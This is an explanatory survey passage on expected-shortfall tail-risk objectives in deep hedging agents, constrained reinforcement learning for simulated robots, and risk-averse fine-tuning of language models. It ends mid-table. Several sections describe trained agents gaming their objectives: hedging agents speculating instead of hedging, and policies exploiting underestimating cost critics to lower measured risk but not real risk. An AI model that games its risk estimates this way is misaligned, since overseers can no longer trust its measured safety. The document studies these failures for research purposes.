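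Banks can still use VaR to manage their own trading. Once it no longer determines capital, they have one less reason to push it down, so the figure may become more accurate. But internal limits can still give traders a reason to lower it. JPMorgan's traders wanted a lower VaR in January 2012 mainly because of such a limit.

An AI developer could adapt the rule about missing prices and refuse to rely on a learned tail estimate for any kind of harm with too few real observations. This would rule out learned estimates for the rarest harms first, which are often the ones a tail-risk objective is meant to control. The developer would then need fixed restrictions for those harms, such as forbidding certain actions, which would make the system less useful.

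## Hedging agents trained on expected shortfall

Regulators adopted ES to set capital requirements, but a bank can also use it to train a neural network. Since 2018 researchers, some of them at J.P. Morgan, have trained networks in simulated markets to hedge options by minimizing ES. Hedging is a useful test of a tail-risk objective because researchers can easily compare a trained network's hedges with those of an existing standard method.

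### Delta hedging

Suppose a share costs 100, and a bank sells a call option on it for 3.16. The option lets the buyer purchase the share for 100 in 63 trading days. If the share then costs 110, the bank pays out 10, for a net loss of 6.84.

To protect itself, the bank can hold some of the shares. If the option's value rises by 0.50 when the share price rises by 1, the option's delta is 0.50, and the bank holds half a share. If the price then rises slightly, the bank loses as much on the option as it gains on the half-share. Delta rises and falls with the share price, so the bank has to keep buying and selling shares to match it, a practice called delta hedging.

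If the bank could trade continuously and without cost in a market with constant volatility, its shares and cash would end up worth exactly what it owed. Economists call a market complete if trading can reproduce every payoff this way. In practice the bank trades perhaps once a day, pays trading costs and faces changing volatility, so some hedging error remains.

### Training a network to hedge

Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, let a neural network choose the holdings instead. Each day the network receives the market's current state and its own previous position, and returns a new position. With *Z* for the option's payoff and *V* for the final value of the hedging portfolio, training looks for the network weights *θ* that solve

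$$\min_\theta\ \mathrm{ES}_a\big(Z - V_\theta\big)$$

The network needs only simulated price paths, so a developer can include trading costs and borrowing limits that would make the problem very hard to solve with formulas.

In a test without trading costs, an agent trained on the worst 50% of outcomes ended up close to the textbook hedge. An agent trained on the worst 1% had smaller extreme losses but a larger average error. However, the simulated prices had no tendency to rise or fall (no drift), so no trading strategy could make money on average. Buehler and colleagues warned that some strategies would do so in other markets. Selling options, for example, usually earns money on average but can cause drastic losses.

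### Hedging plus a side bet

Horikawa and Nakagawa (2024), in *Relationship between deep hedging and delta hedging*, concluded that a deep hedging network's position is the delta hedge plus a "statistical arbitrage", a trading strategy that needs no initial money and has a risk below zero. Under the chosen risk measure, this strategy is safer than doing nothing.

The reason is simple if the market is complete. Let *p* be the option's price and *G* the trading gains from a strategy, with *δ* for the network's holdings and Δ for the delta hedge. Ignoring interest and trading costs, *Z* equals *p* + *G*(Δ), because the delta hedge works perfectly. The network's loss is then

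$$Z - p - G(\delta) = G(\Delta) - G(\delta) = -G(\delta - \Delta)$$

The option no longer affects the problem, so training can only reduce the risk of the extra position, *δ* − Δ. If every extra position has a positive ES, the best choice is to hold none, but if some position has a negative ES, the network will add it.

Real markets are incomplete, so adding a position to the delta hedge might also reduce the remaining hedging error. *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the extra position a network learns reduces this error or is a statistical arbitrage.

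### Eight tail levels

They fitted a GARCH model to daily values of the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020, using a version in which volatility rises more after falls than after gains. They trained each agent on 400,000 simulated paths and tested it on another 100,000. Every agent had sold the 63-day option described above, at 3.16, and could borrow at most 100. The agents differed only in the tail level of the ES they minimized:

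| Outcomes averaged in training | Agent's ES | Delta hedging's ES | Average profit of the extra position | ES of the extra position | Rank correlation with delta hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 99% | −1.92 | −0.55 | 1.37 | −1.31 | −0.27 |
| Worst 95% | −1.85 | −0.50 | 1.37 | −1.17 | −0.27 |
| Worst 90% | −1.77 | −0.44 | 1.37 | −1.04 | −0.27 |
| Worst 80% | −1.58 | −0.32 | 1.37 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
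| Worst 50% | −0.61 | 0.18 | 1.37 | 0.07 | −0.27 |
| Worst 15% | 1.51 | 1.63 | −0.04 | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| Worst 10% | 2.06 | 2.18 | −0.23 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| Worst 5% | 3.10 | 3.22 | −0.37 | 2.12 | 0.97 |

The last column shows whether an agent held more shares when delta hedging called for more. The agents trained on the worst 50% or more did not, and had mostly stopped hedging. They earned 1.37 more on average than delta hedging, or 43% of the option's price, but the extra position also had a fat tail of large losses. The agents trained on the worst 15%, 10% or 5% did hedge. The worst-5% agent's ES was about 4% lower than delta hedging's, but its average profit was also 0.37 lower.

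The first five agents' profits are so similar that all five probably hit the borrowing limit. With 3.16 from the option and 100 of borrowed money, an agent could hold at most about 1.03 shares at the start, nearly twice the delta hedge. If a bank holds one share throughout and the price rises, the gain on the share pays the option's buyer and the bank keeps the 3.16 (less interest). If the price falls by 20, the option expires worthless but the bank is down 16.84. A delta hedger would have sold most of its shares as the price fell.

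### Why a broad average rewards a bet

The simulated share price rose by 0.06% a day on average, or nearly 4% over the life of the option. An agent could therefore profit by holding more shares than the hedge required, and the tail level determined whether this profit counted in its favour.

Suppose a bet wins 3 with probability 90% and loses 10 with probability 10%. The worst 50% of outcomes consists of all the losses and another 40% in which the bet wins:

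$$\mathrm{ES}_{50\%} = \frac{0.1 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 3}{0.5} = -0.4$$

The bet appears to have negative risk, and doubling it makes the measured risk twice as negative. The same bet has an expected shortfall (ES) of 5.7 over the worst 15% of outcomes and 10 over the worst 5%. Its ES changes sign at about the worst 43%. In the experiment, the agents switched from hedging to betting somewhere between the worst 15% and the worst 50%, a range that François and colleagues did not test. The exact switching point would depend on the drift and the volatility.

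The average loss over the worst 99% of outcomes leaves out only the best 1%, so an agent that minimizes it is in effect maximizing average profit. The agent did what this objective rewarded, so its behavior is not a failure of a true tail objective. Still, a developer who knew only that it had been trained on ES might have expected caution. Horikawa and Nakagawa list avoiding the need to estimate the drift as an advantage of ES, but the experiment suggests that ES has this advantage only if the tail is narrow enough.

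The bet also relied on an imprecise estimate of the average daily return. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, which is roughly what the option's price implies, five years of data can determine that average only to within about 0.06 percentage points. The true average could therefore have been close to zero. Testing on 100,000 new paths from the same simulator could not reveal an error in the estimate.

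### Removing the drift

A developer can also change the simulator so that it doesn't reward betting. In a later paper whose main title is also *Deep Hedging*, Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) noted that ten years of rising share prices could teach a machine that "selling puts and being long the market is a winning strategy". (A put pays out when the price falls.) The machine would then combine its hedge with a bet unrelated to the option.

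The method first trains an agent that has no option contract to hedge, which shows how much money can be made in the simulated market. It then gives less weight to paths on which that agent did well and more to those on which it did badly. Suppose a share is equally likely to rise by 10 or fall by 6, for an average gain of 2. Weighting the rise at 37.5% and the fall at 62.5% makes the average gain zero. An agent trained with these weights has no reason to hold shares except to hedge.

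François and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the worst-50% agent speculated even though its extra position, with an ES of 0.07, did not meet the formal definition of statistical arbitrage. But the method removes every strategy with a positive average profit, including those that do not meet that definition. Without its average profit of 1.37, the extra position would have looked much riskier. The 2018 experiment supports this, since an agent trained on the worst 50% hedged properly in a market without drift, although that market also differed in other ways.

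Removing the drift protects the hedge from errors in the estimated average return, but it does not correct the simulator's other errors. It only changes the weights on the simulated paths, so it cannot add a crash that none of them contain.

### Hedging with a second option

A bank can often hedge better by trading another option as well as the share, but this also gives an agent more ways to bet. François, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface*, trained agents to hedge a straddle, a call and a put with the same strike price. The agents could trade the share and a call that expired later than the straddle.

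Without trading costs, the agent trained on the worst 5% of outcomes had an expected shortfall (ES) of 0.51 on a straddle worth 7.55 on average, compared with 1.93 for the standard method of hedging with two instruments. The agents' extra positions had clearly positive ES at every level of trading costs, and their holdings of the second option were almost uncorrelated with its average profit.

The study found no speculation, but it did not test the conditions that had produced speculation in 2024. It used ES only over the worst 5% of outcomes, along with two measures based on squared errors. It also penalized agents if the shortfall in the hedge ever exceeded the portfolio's initial value, to discourage them from raising their bets after losses. The results therefore confirm that ES over a narrow tail works with more instruments, but they do not show what ES over a broad tail would do.

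The 2025 study also found a drawback to judging the agent only by its final result. When trading was costly, the agent trained on expected shortfall let its hedge drift further from the option's value before the end than the other trained agents did. This did not hurt its score if the hedge caught up by the end. A real bank might have to post collateral in the meantime, and LTCM's lenders did not wait for its positions to recover.

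### Fitting the extreme tail during training

Narrowing the tail removes the reward for betting but leaves fewer observations to learn from. Only 50 of 50,000 paths fall in the worst 0.1%. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) extended the earlier work on extreme value theory to neural networks.

At each training step their method simulates losses under the current policy and picks a threshold *u*, somewhere between the start of the worst 20% and the start of the worst 1%. It fits a curve called a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed *u*. The curve has a scale *σ* and a shape *ξ*, and a larger *ξ* means a fatter tail. If *q* is the share of losses above *u*, the estimate is

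$$\mathrm{ES}_a \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1 + \frac{(q/a)^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right)$$

Suppose 1% of losses exceed 10, and *σ* is 5. At the worst-0.1% level, ES is 34.5 if *ξ* is 0.2 and 49.8 if *ξ* is 0.4. The method uses ten times as many observations as a plain average of the worst 0.1% of losses, but its estimate depends heavily on the fitted shape, *ξ*. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the method reverts to the plain average.

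Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested it on an option to buy a share for 140 when the price was 100. The simulated price jumped about once in ten years, typically by around 50%, and nearly always upwards. They compared two agents that differed only in how training estimated ES at the worst-0.1% level. One test used 100,000 ordinary paths, and the other used 3,000 paths from the 0.1% on which the option paid out most:

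| Hedging loss | Plain ES | Extreme-value ES |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths: average | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths: largest | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| Extreme paths: average | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths: exceeded on 5% of paths | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths: largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The agents performed almost equally well on ordinary paths, but on the extreme paths it was designed for, the extreme-value method cut the average loss by 43%. In a separate comparison over four training runs, however, the two methods had similar expected shortfall at the worst-0.1% level, so the smaller losses on large jumps may come with larger losses on other bad paths.

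A shortage of data may not fully explain the advantage either. The advantage persisted when the number of training paths rose from 50,000 to 400,000, and neither method clearly improved. If the plain method's only problem had been too few observations, eight times as many should have helped it.

### Markets unlike the simulator

The extreme paths came from the same simulator as the training paths, with the same frequency and size of jumps. The test therefore shows how the agents handle rare events of a kind they were trained on, but not how they would perform if real jumps were larger, more frequent, or in the other direction.

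Some researchers have tried to prepare agents for the possibility that the market model they train on is wrong. *Deep Gamma Hedging* (2024) trains agents against the worst of several market models, and finds that the best strategy is then close to a conventional hedge, even with trading costs. This suggests that some of an agent's advantage over conventional methods depends on knowing the market's true probabilities. Training this way protects an agent only against the models the developer included.

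Sakuma (2026), in *Robust Hedging Valuation Adjustment for Deep Hedging Policies under Market Frictions*, limits ES at the worst-5% level and then compares the costs of trained agents and conventional rules. Without the limit, an agent that hardly hedges can look cheapest. To test the costs under stress, Sakuma gives more weight to the most expensive simulated paths. Like removing the drift, this cannot add new paths. Under the strictest limit, a conventional rule was cheapest in the two more liquid markets, and a trained agent was cheapest in the least liquid one.

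The 2025 study came closest to a test on real prices, running its agents on 296 straddles between 1996 and 2020. The trained agents did better than the standard methods. But the researchers had fitted the simulator to the same years, so it already reflected the crises of 2008 and 2020. The worst 5% is also only about 15 straddles, and many of those probably overlapped, because a new 63-day straddle began every 21 days. A harder test would be to fit the simulator to data from before 2007, train the agent in that simulator, and then run it on 2008 prices.

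## Simulated robots trained to limit their worst episodes

A hedging agent's trades do not move the simulated prices, so a developer can generate all the price paths before training starts. A robot's actions, however, determine where it goes next and which dangers it meets. If it never finds a safe way to do its task, it has no examples of one to learn from.

### Two scores instead of one

Constrained reinforcement learning gives a system two scores for each episode, meaning one complete run of the task. Reward measures how well the system does the task, and cost measures harm, such as the time a robot spends in a hazard. With *R* for an episode's total reward, *C* for its total cost and *d* for a fixed budget, the usual aim is

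$$\max_\pi\ E[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C] \le d$$

Many methods turn this into a single objective by charging the policy a price *λ* for each unit of cost:

$$E[R] - \lambda\,(E[C] - d)$$

The penalty weight usually rises while average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Suppose a shortcut adds 4 to the reward and 10 to the cost. At a weight of 0.3 the penalty is 3, so the shortcut is still worth taking, but at 0.5 the penalty is 5 and it isn't.

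This rule doesn't account for how cost is spread across episodes. A policy with no cost in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten has an average cost of 10, well within a budget of 25. Its expected shortfall (ES) over the worst 10% of episodes is 100.

### How a critic learns the tail

An ordinary cost critic predicts the average future cost of an action. A distributional critic predicts several quantiles of that future cost, for example 16 spread evenly through its distribution. It learns them by quantile regression, which uses the same kind of scoring rule that is used to evaluate VaR forecasts.

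One output estimates the level that future cost should exceed 10% of the time. After each step, the training target is the cost of that step plus 0.99 times the predicted cost still to come. If the target is above the output, training raises the output by 0.9 of a small amount. If the target is below, training lowers the output by 0.1 of that amount. The increases and decreases balance when 10% of targets are above the output, because 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1.

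Averaging the highest outputs gives a learned estimate of ES. With 16 outputs, the top four cover the worst 25%. Training then moves the policy towards actions with a high value of

$$\text{predicted reward} - \lambda \times \text{predicted ES of cost}$$

If each unit of ES lowers an action's score by 0.2, an action with a reward of 8 and an ES of 5 scores 7, while one with a reward of 10 and an ES of 20 scores only 6.

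A critic that underestimates the tail makes dangerous actions look safer than they are. If the penalty weight also depends on the critic, it stays too low. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, therefore set the weight from the costs of recently completed episodes. They also proved that if the predicted quantiles have a root-mean-square error of *δ*, the error in ES over the worst fraction *a* of outcomes is at most *δ*/√*a*. A quantile error of 5 could thus produce an ES error of about 16 at the worst-10% level and 50 at the worst-1% level, since most of the error may lie in the tail. Their method had the lowest average cost in seven of ten tasks, but average costs can't show whether the tail improved.

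### Five algorithms on navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the tail directly. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks, with a budget of 25 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In its navigation tasks a robot moves towards goals or buttons and incurs cost for every step on which it breaks a safety rule, for example by being in a hazard. After training, they ran each policy for 100 new episodes, each with a new random layout, and averaged the ten costliest. They tested all five algorithms on a task called PointGoal1:

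| Algorithm | Average reward | Average cost | ES, worst 10% | ES as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |

On two other navigation tasks ES ranged from 246 to 455, or up to 18.2 times the budget.

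The paper's title fits only CPO. The other four algorithms also exceeded the budget on average, so their most basic problem was failing to meet the constraint they were trained on. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, give some idea of how often a policy is safe on average but not in its worst episodes. They trained 175 policies on five tasks with an artificial cost that occasionally spiked, and 18 met the budget on average but exceeded it in the worst 5% of episodes. However, they tested each policy on only 20 episodes, so "the worst 5%" was a single episode.

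### Stricter constraints

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stronger constraints on two of the navigation tasks, in 38 training runs:

- Thirteen runs used a critic that predicted whether the robot could still avoid a violation. Some of these designs pursued reward only where it could.
- Four runs told the policy how much of its budget was left, and replaced the reward with a penalty once the budget was gone.
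- Twelve runs set the price of cost from the last ten training episodes, using either their ES or their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation. (The worst 10% of ten episodes is just the costliest one.)
- Nine runs used a distributional critic with 32 quantiles.

None of them worked. As the penalties grew, reward fell towards zero, but ES on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On the other task, ES stayed between 200 and 420.

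This is worse than a trade-off between safety and reward, because the trained policies gave up nearly all the reward and still had a far worse tail than a robot that did nothing. The hazards in PointGoal1 do not move, so a robot that started outside them and stayed still would have no cost.

### Success on running tasks

The same collection includes tasks in which a simulated body learns to run and incurs a cost of 1 for every time step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming had much better results on these tasks with a method called OQ-SAC. It penalizes the worst 25% of predicted cost and, while collecting data, shifts the robot's actions towards ones that might turn out better than the critics' estimates. ES was within the budget in every run on three of the four running tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth.

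The tail critic doesn't seem to have been the reason, as the results for a one-legged runner called Hopper show:

| Method on Hopper | Average reward | ES, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| OQ-SAC | 877 | 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC, penalizing average cost instead of the tail | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| OQ-SAC, without the shift in exploration | 1,162 | 5.4 |
| WCSAC, a tail critic that assumes a bell curve | 1,016 | 179.8 |
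| SAC-Lagrangian, limiting average cost to 25 | 1,164 | 97 |

The version that penalized average cost earned more reward than the full method and had just as safe a tail. SAC-Lagrangian also kept its tail within the budget when Tetteh and Fleming lowered its average-cost target from 25 to 5, though they tried this in only one run. The strength of the penalty may matter more than the part of the distribution it applies to. All three versions of OQ-SAC used a fixed penalty weight of 30 on this task, while WCSAC used a weight of 5.

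### Safe and rewarding episodes

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that training can control the tail when a policy reliably produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC earned high rewards on two running tasks while staying within the budget in 100% of episodes on one and 99.5% on the other. On one navigation task, its safe episodes earned almost nothing. On another, only 7% of episodes were both safe and rewarding.

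This is plausible, but it partly restates the result. If ten or more episodes out of 100 exceed the budget, the average of the worst ten must exceed it. Any policy with a safe tail therefore has more than 90% of its episodes, or very nearly that many, within the budget. It would be more informative to count the safe and rewarding episodes early in training and see whether the count predicts the outcome.

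An experiment that varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 gave mixed support, with one training run for each number:

| Hazards | Average reward | Episodes within budget | ES, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With one hazard, safe and rewarding episodes were very common, but the tail still exceeded the cost budget. The penalty per unit of cost was only 0.06 throughout, so a higher penalty might have been enough to bring the tail within the budget. With two hazards, the six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177, which suggests the robot occasionally got stuck in a hazard.

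At least one method controlled the tail on each running task, but none did on the navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming point out that some other difference between the two kinds of task could therefore be responsible. A runner can avoid cost in every episode by running more slowly, while a navigating robot needs a different route for each layout.

### One state and a whole episode

The critic's estimate also differs from the total episode cost that the safety budget limits, because the critic predicts discounted cost from one state onwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 on each of steps 501 to 550 adds 50 to the total but only about 0.26 to the prediction made at the start. The prediction rises as the robot gets closer to the danger, when the robot may have fewer ways to avoid it.

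The critic's prediction also doesn't depend on the cost the robot has already incurred. A robot that has used 24 of its budget of 25 gets the same prediction as one in the same place that has used none, although only the second can take another ten steps in a hazard without exceeding the budget. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* notes that the best policy for the ES of a total generally depends on what has happened so far. Giving the policy the remaining budget as an input addresses this problem, but the four runs that did so also failed.

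A tail critic may also add little when the risk comes from the layout. Suppose one layout in ten leads to a cost of 100 for certain, the others lead to none, and the robot can see which it is in. The average future cost and its ES are then both 100 in the bad layout and both 0 in the others. A tail critic therefore produces the same estimates as an ordinary one, even though the ES over all episodes is ten times the average.

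### Learning from two episodes out of twenty

The simplest way to train against ES, which needs no critic, is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst ones and make the actions in them less likely, in proportion to how far each episode's return fell below the tail threshold. With a batch of 20 episodes and a worst-10% objective, training uses only two of them.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* tested this on a maze with a reward of −1 for each step and 10 for reaching the goal. The shortest route crosses a square whose reward varies widely, so a cautious policy should take a longer one. Early in training, many episodes run out of time with the same low score. If the two worst episodes both ran out of time, neither is below the threshold and the policy doesn't change. An episode that happened to reach the goal would have been useful, but the method discards it.

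The plain method never learned a reasonable policy in the maze. The paper's remedy adds a second training signal that is based on predicted quantiles and uses all 20 episodes. With this signal, the policy quickly settled on the longer route. In a pole-balancing task, with four of 20 episodes in the tail, the plain method learned to avoid the risky region, but more slowly. A shortage of tail episodes can therefore delay learning or prevent it.

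The shortage grows as the tail narrows. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that the relative variance of an ES estimate is roughly proportional to 1/(*aN*), where *N* is the number of episodes. Moving from the worst 10% to the worst 2% thus takes five times as many episodes for the same precision. Their alternative needs only the average cost *μ* and its standard deviation *σ*, which every episode helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality states that for any distribution and any limit *ℓ* above the average,

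$$P(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell-\mu)^2}$$

To guarantee that the chance of a violation is at most 2%, the limit must be seven standard deviations above the average. A bell curve would require only about two, but on one task, a bell curve with the right average and standard deviation understated the chance of a violation by a factor of about two million.

Tangri and Calliess trained policies to exceed a cost limit in at most 2% of episodes, with 30 runs for each method, and compared theirs with one that limits ES using a distributional critic:

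| Task | Runs that complied: Cantelli | Runs that complied: ES | Reward: Cantelli | Reward: ES | Reward with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt (walking on a limited battery) | 100% | 0% | 81 | 123 | 1,321 |
| PointGoal | 87% | 87% | 4.0 | 6.4 | 69.0 |
| IcyLake (crossing a frozen lake) | 87% | 53% | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The Cantelli method stayed within the limit at least as often on every task but always earned less reward. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, it earned only about 6% of the reward available without a limit.

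PointGoal is a rebuilt version of the task on which Tetteh and Fleming's stricter constraints failed. Both methods here usually kept costs above 100 rare, but they also lost nearly all the reward. Their limit of 100 was looser than a budget of 25, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that better training could have made the tail safer in Tetteh and Fleming's runs, even if it could not have preserved the reward.

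### A wrong tail and a wrong policy

Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, show how an error in a critic's tail can lead to the wrong policy. They studied flow critics, which learn to turn random numbers into samples of future reward. The standard training method pairs random numbers with target rewards arbitrarily, so the same number may go with a very low reward in one update and a very high one in the next. The critic tends to learn something in between, which blurs the extremes. Groom and colleagues instead sort the random numbers and the rewards, so that the lowest number goes with the lowest reward.

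They trained policies to maximize the average reward in the worst 10% of outcomes on a small problem about when to replace a machine. The best possible value is −18.50:

| Critic | Error in the predicted tail | Runs that found the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, arbitrary pairs | 48.1 to 49.4 | 0 of 6 |
| Flow, sorted pairs | 7.8 to 8.3 | 5 of 6 |
| Value Flows (an earlier flow critic) | 8.6 | 5 of 6 |
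| IQN (quantile regression) | 5.3 | 6 of 6 |
| C51 (probabilities for fixed outcomes) | 1.3 | 6 of 6 |

With arbitrary pairs, all six runs chose the policy with the best overall average, even though the developer had asked for a cautious one. That policy's worst-10% value is −20.08. Giving the critic 16 times as much computation for each prediction did not change the result.

A large error does not always change the decision. Groom and colleagues had critics choose between two actions with the same average but different spreads, and the blurred critic chose correctly almost every time because its errors left the actions in the same order. With a cost limit, the size of the error also matters. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, but a cost critic that underestimates costs can make a policy unsafe. If every prediction is 30 too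 low, the ranking is still perfect, but an action with a cost of 50 is predicted to cost 20 and passes a limit of 25.

### Failure to learn or gaming

A policy can have a bad tail after training for two reasons. It may have failed to learn, in which case the measured risk stays high and anyone who adds up the costs of completed episodes can see the problem. Or it may have learned to exploit errors in the risk estimate, which lowers the measured risk but not the real risk.

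Tetteh and Fleming's navigation results mainly show that the robots failed to learn. Twelve of their runs set the penalty weight on cost from completed episodes, which a critic's errors cannot distort, and those runs failed too. Groom and colleagues' result is a case of model risk. The critic's error came from how it was trained, and the policy did not learn to steer toward situations where the critic was wrong.

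The best evidence of gaming comes from *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), which studies critics that predict average cost. When a policy is over its budget, some methods update the critic as if the robot will next take the action with the lowest predicted cost. The critic has often underestimated that action's cost, so the underestimate enters the update target and spreads to predictions for earlier states. The paper attributes many of the violations during training to this bias.

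One defence is to train several critics and use their average prediction plus a multiple of their disagreement, as *Don't Trade Off Safety* does. To test whether disagreement reveals missing data, Hou and colleagues deleted part of the training data and retrained the critics, which then disagreed more about the deleted region. But critics can also agree and all be wrong, for instance if a rare failure is missing from all their training data.

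A developer can tell the two problems apart by comparing the critic's predicted costs with the discounted costs the policy then incurs, much as a bank backtests VaR. If both stay high, training has failed to find a safe policy. If the predictions fall but the incurred costs don't, the policy is exploiting the critic.

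## Language models fine-tuned against the worst scores of a learned model

Safety-Gymnasium records a safety violation whenever a simulated robot enters a hazard, so researchers can add up the true total. No simulator can do this for the harm in a chatbot's answers, so developers train a second model to score them. Developers cannot find that model's errors by adding up its scores.

### Fine-tuning from human feedback

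A developer starts with a language model that already imitates good answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns scores that predict their choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, only the difference between two scores matters:

$$P(\text{a person prefers answer 1}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points to 95%. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to find the language model *π* that maximizes

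$$E[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here *π*₀ is the starting model, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the new model differs from it. The divergence is 0 if the two models are identical, and 0.69 if the new model gives only half of the old answers, each twice as often. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and co-authors introduced in 2023, people judge helpfulness and harm separately. The method trains a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harm judgments, then maximizes reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. As with the robots' cost budgets, the average can stay below the limit even if a few answers are very harmful.

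A developer who switches to expected shortfall (ES) must decide whether to calculate it over the answers to all prompts together or for each prompt separately. Suppose one prompt in 100 always produces an answer with a harm score of 100, and answers to the other prompts always score 0. Over the worst 1% of all answers, ES is 100. If the developer calculates ES for each prompt and then averages the results, the average is 1, the same as the ordinary mean score, so the dangerous prompt gets no extra weight.

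### Training on the lowest-scoring answers

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) pools the answers and, like the simplest method for robots, trains only on the lowest-scoring part of each batch. Early in training it uses the whole batch, so that the model also trains on successful answers, then gradually reduces this to the chosen fraction.

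They tested it mainly on GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters, and once on GPT-J, with 6 billion. The models had to complete film reviews in a positive tone, or complete online comments without toxic language. These are the average scores on the hardest prompts, where higher is better:

| Task | Original model | Ordinary RLHF | Trained on worst scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
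| Film reviews, GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The improvement over ordinary RLHF is clear on the two toxicity tasks. It is less certain on film reviews, where the three GPT-2 runs varied a lot and GPT-J had only one run. The averages include both good and bad answers to each hard prompt, so they don't show how bad the worst answers were. The scores came from public sentiment and toxicity classifiers, which apparently also supplied the training signal, since Chaudhary and colleagues report the scores as rewards.

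The new method also earned a higher average reward than ordinary RLHF over all prompts, which is odd because ordinary RLHF aims directly at that average. When the final share of the batch used for training fell from 40% to 20%, the average reward on film reviews rose from 1.57 to 1.76, while the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Dropping the easy answers may make the optimization stronger, in which case some of the gain would come from that and not from caution.

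### Comparing whole distributions of cost

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's costs with the starting model's at every point in the distribution. When each model's answers are ranked from least to most costly, first-order stochastic dominance means that the new model's cost is no higher than the starting model's at any position. Its ES is then no higher at any tail level.

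Training uses a looser condition. With *Q*₀(*q*) and *Q*(*q*) for the starting and new models' costs at position *q*, and *w*(*q*) for the weight on that position, it requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_0(q)-Q(q),\,0\big)\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa$$

Equal weights treat all positions alike, while putting all the weight on the worst fraction corresponds to ES. But the formula counts only improvements, so with equal weights and *κ* at 10, a model that lowers the cost of 99% of its answers by 11 meets the condition no matter how much the cost of the worst 1% rises. Chittepu and colleagues note that the safety guarantee is complete only if no position gets worse, and they expect such worsening to fade during training.

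They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using human comparisons from a dataset called BeaverTails. Their first test used the same cost model as training. The second used harmful requests from another collection, HarmBench, and an independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, which picked the less harmful of two answers or declared a tie:

| Constraint on cost | Safe answers, training cost model | Wins against Safe RLHF, independent judge | Losses |
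|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost (Safe RLHF) | 93% | – | – |
| Dominance, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Dominance, ES weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Dominance, weights rising smoothly towards the tail | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |

According to the cost model, ES weights cut the share of unsafe answers from 7% to 3%. The independent judge's scores showed a lead of only 3.7 percentage points, well within the variation between the three training runs, though the last version had a clearer lead. The two tests used different prompts, so errors in the cost model may not explain the smaller gain.

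### One model with adjustable caution

A medical service may need more caution than a creative-writing tool. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model that takes the tail level as an input, so a user can change the level without retraining. A small network predicts the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for each prompt and tail level. The objective averages each prompt's ES over all prompts, so it can underweight a few dangerous prompts.

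The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, and trained it on the worst 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of answers. The tests used tail levels in between. On a task about avoiding harmful answers, the average scores within each tail were as follows, with higher scores being safer:

| Model | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.83 | −2.38 |
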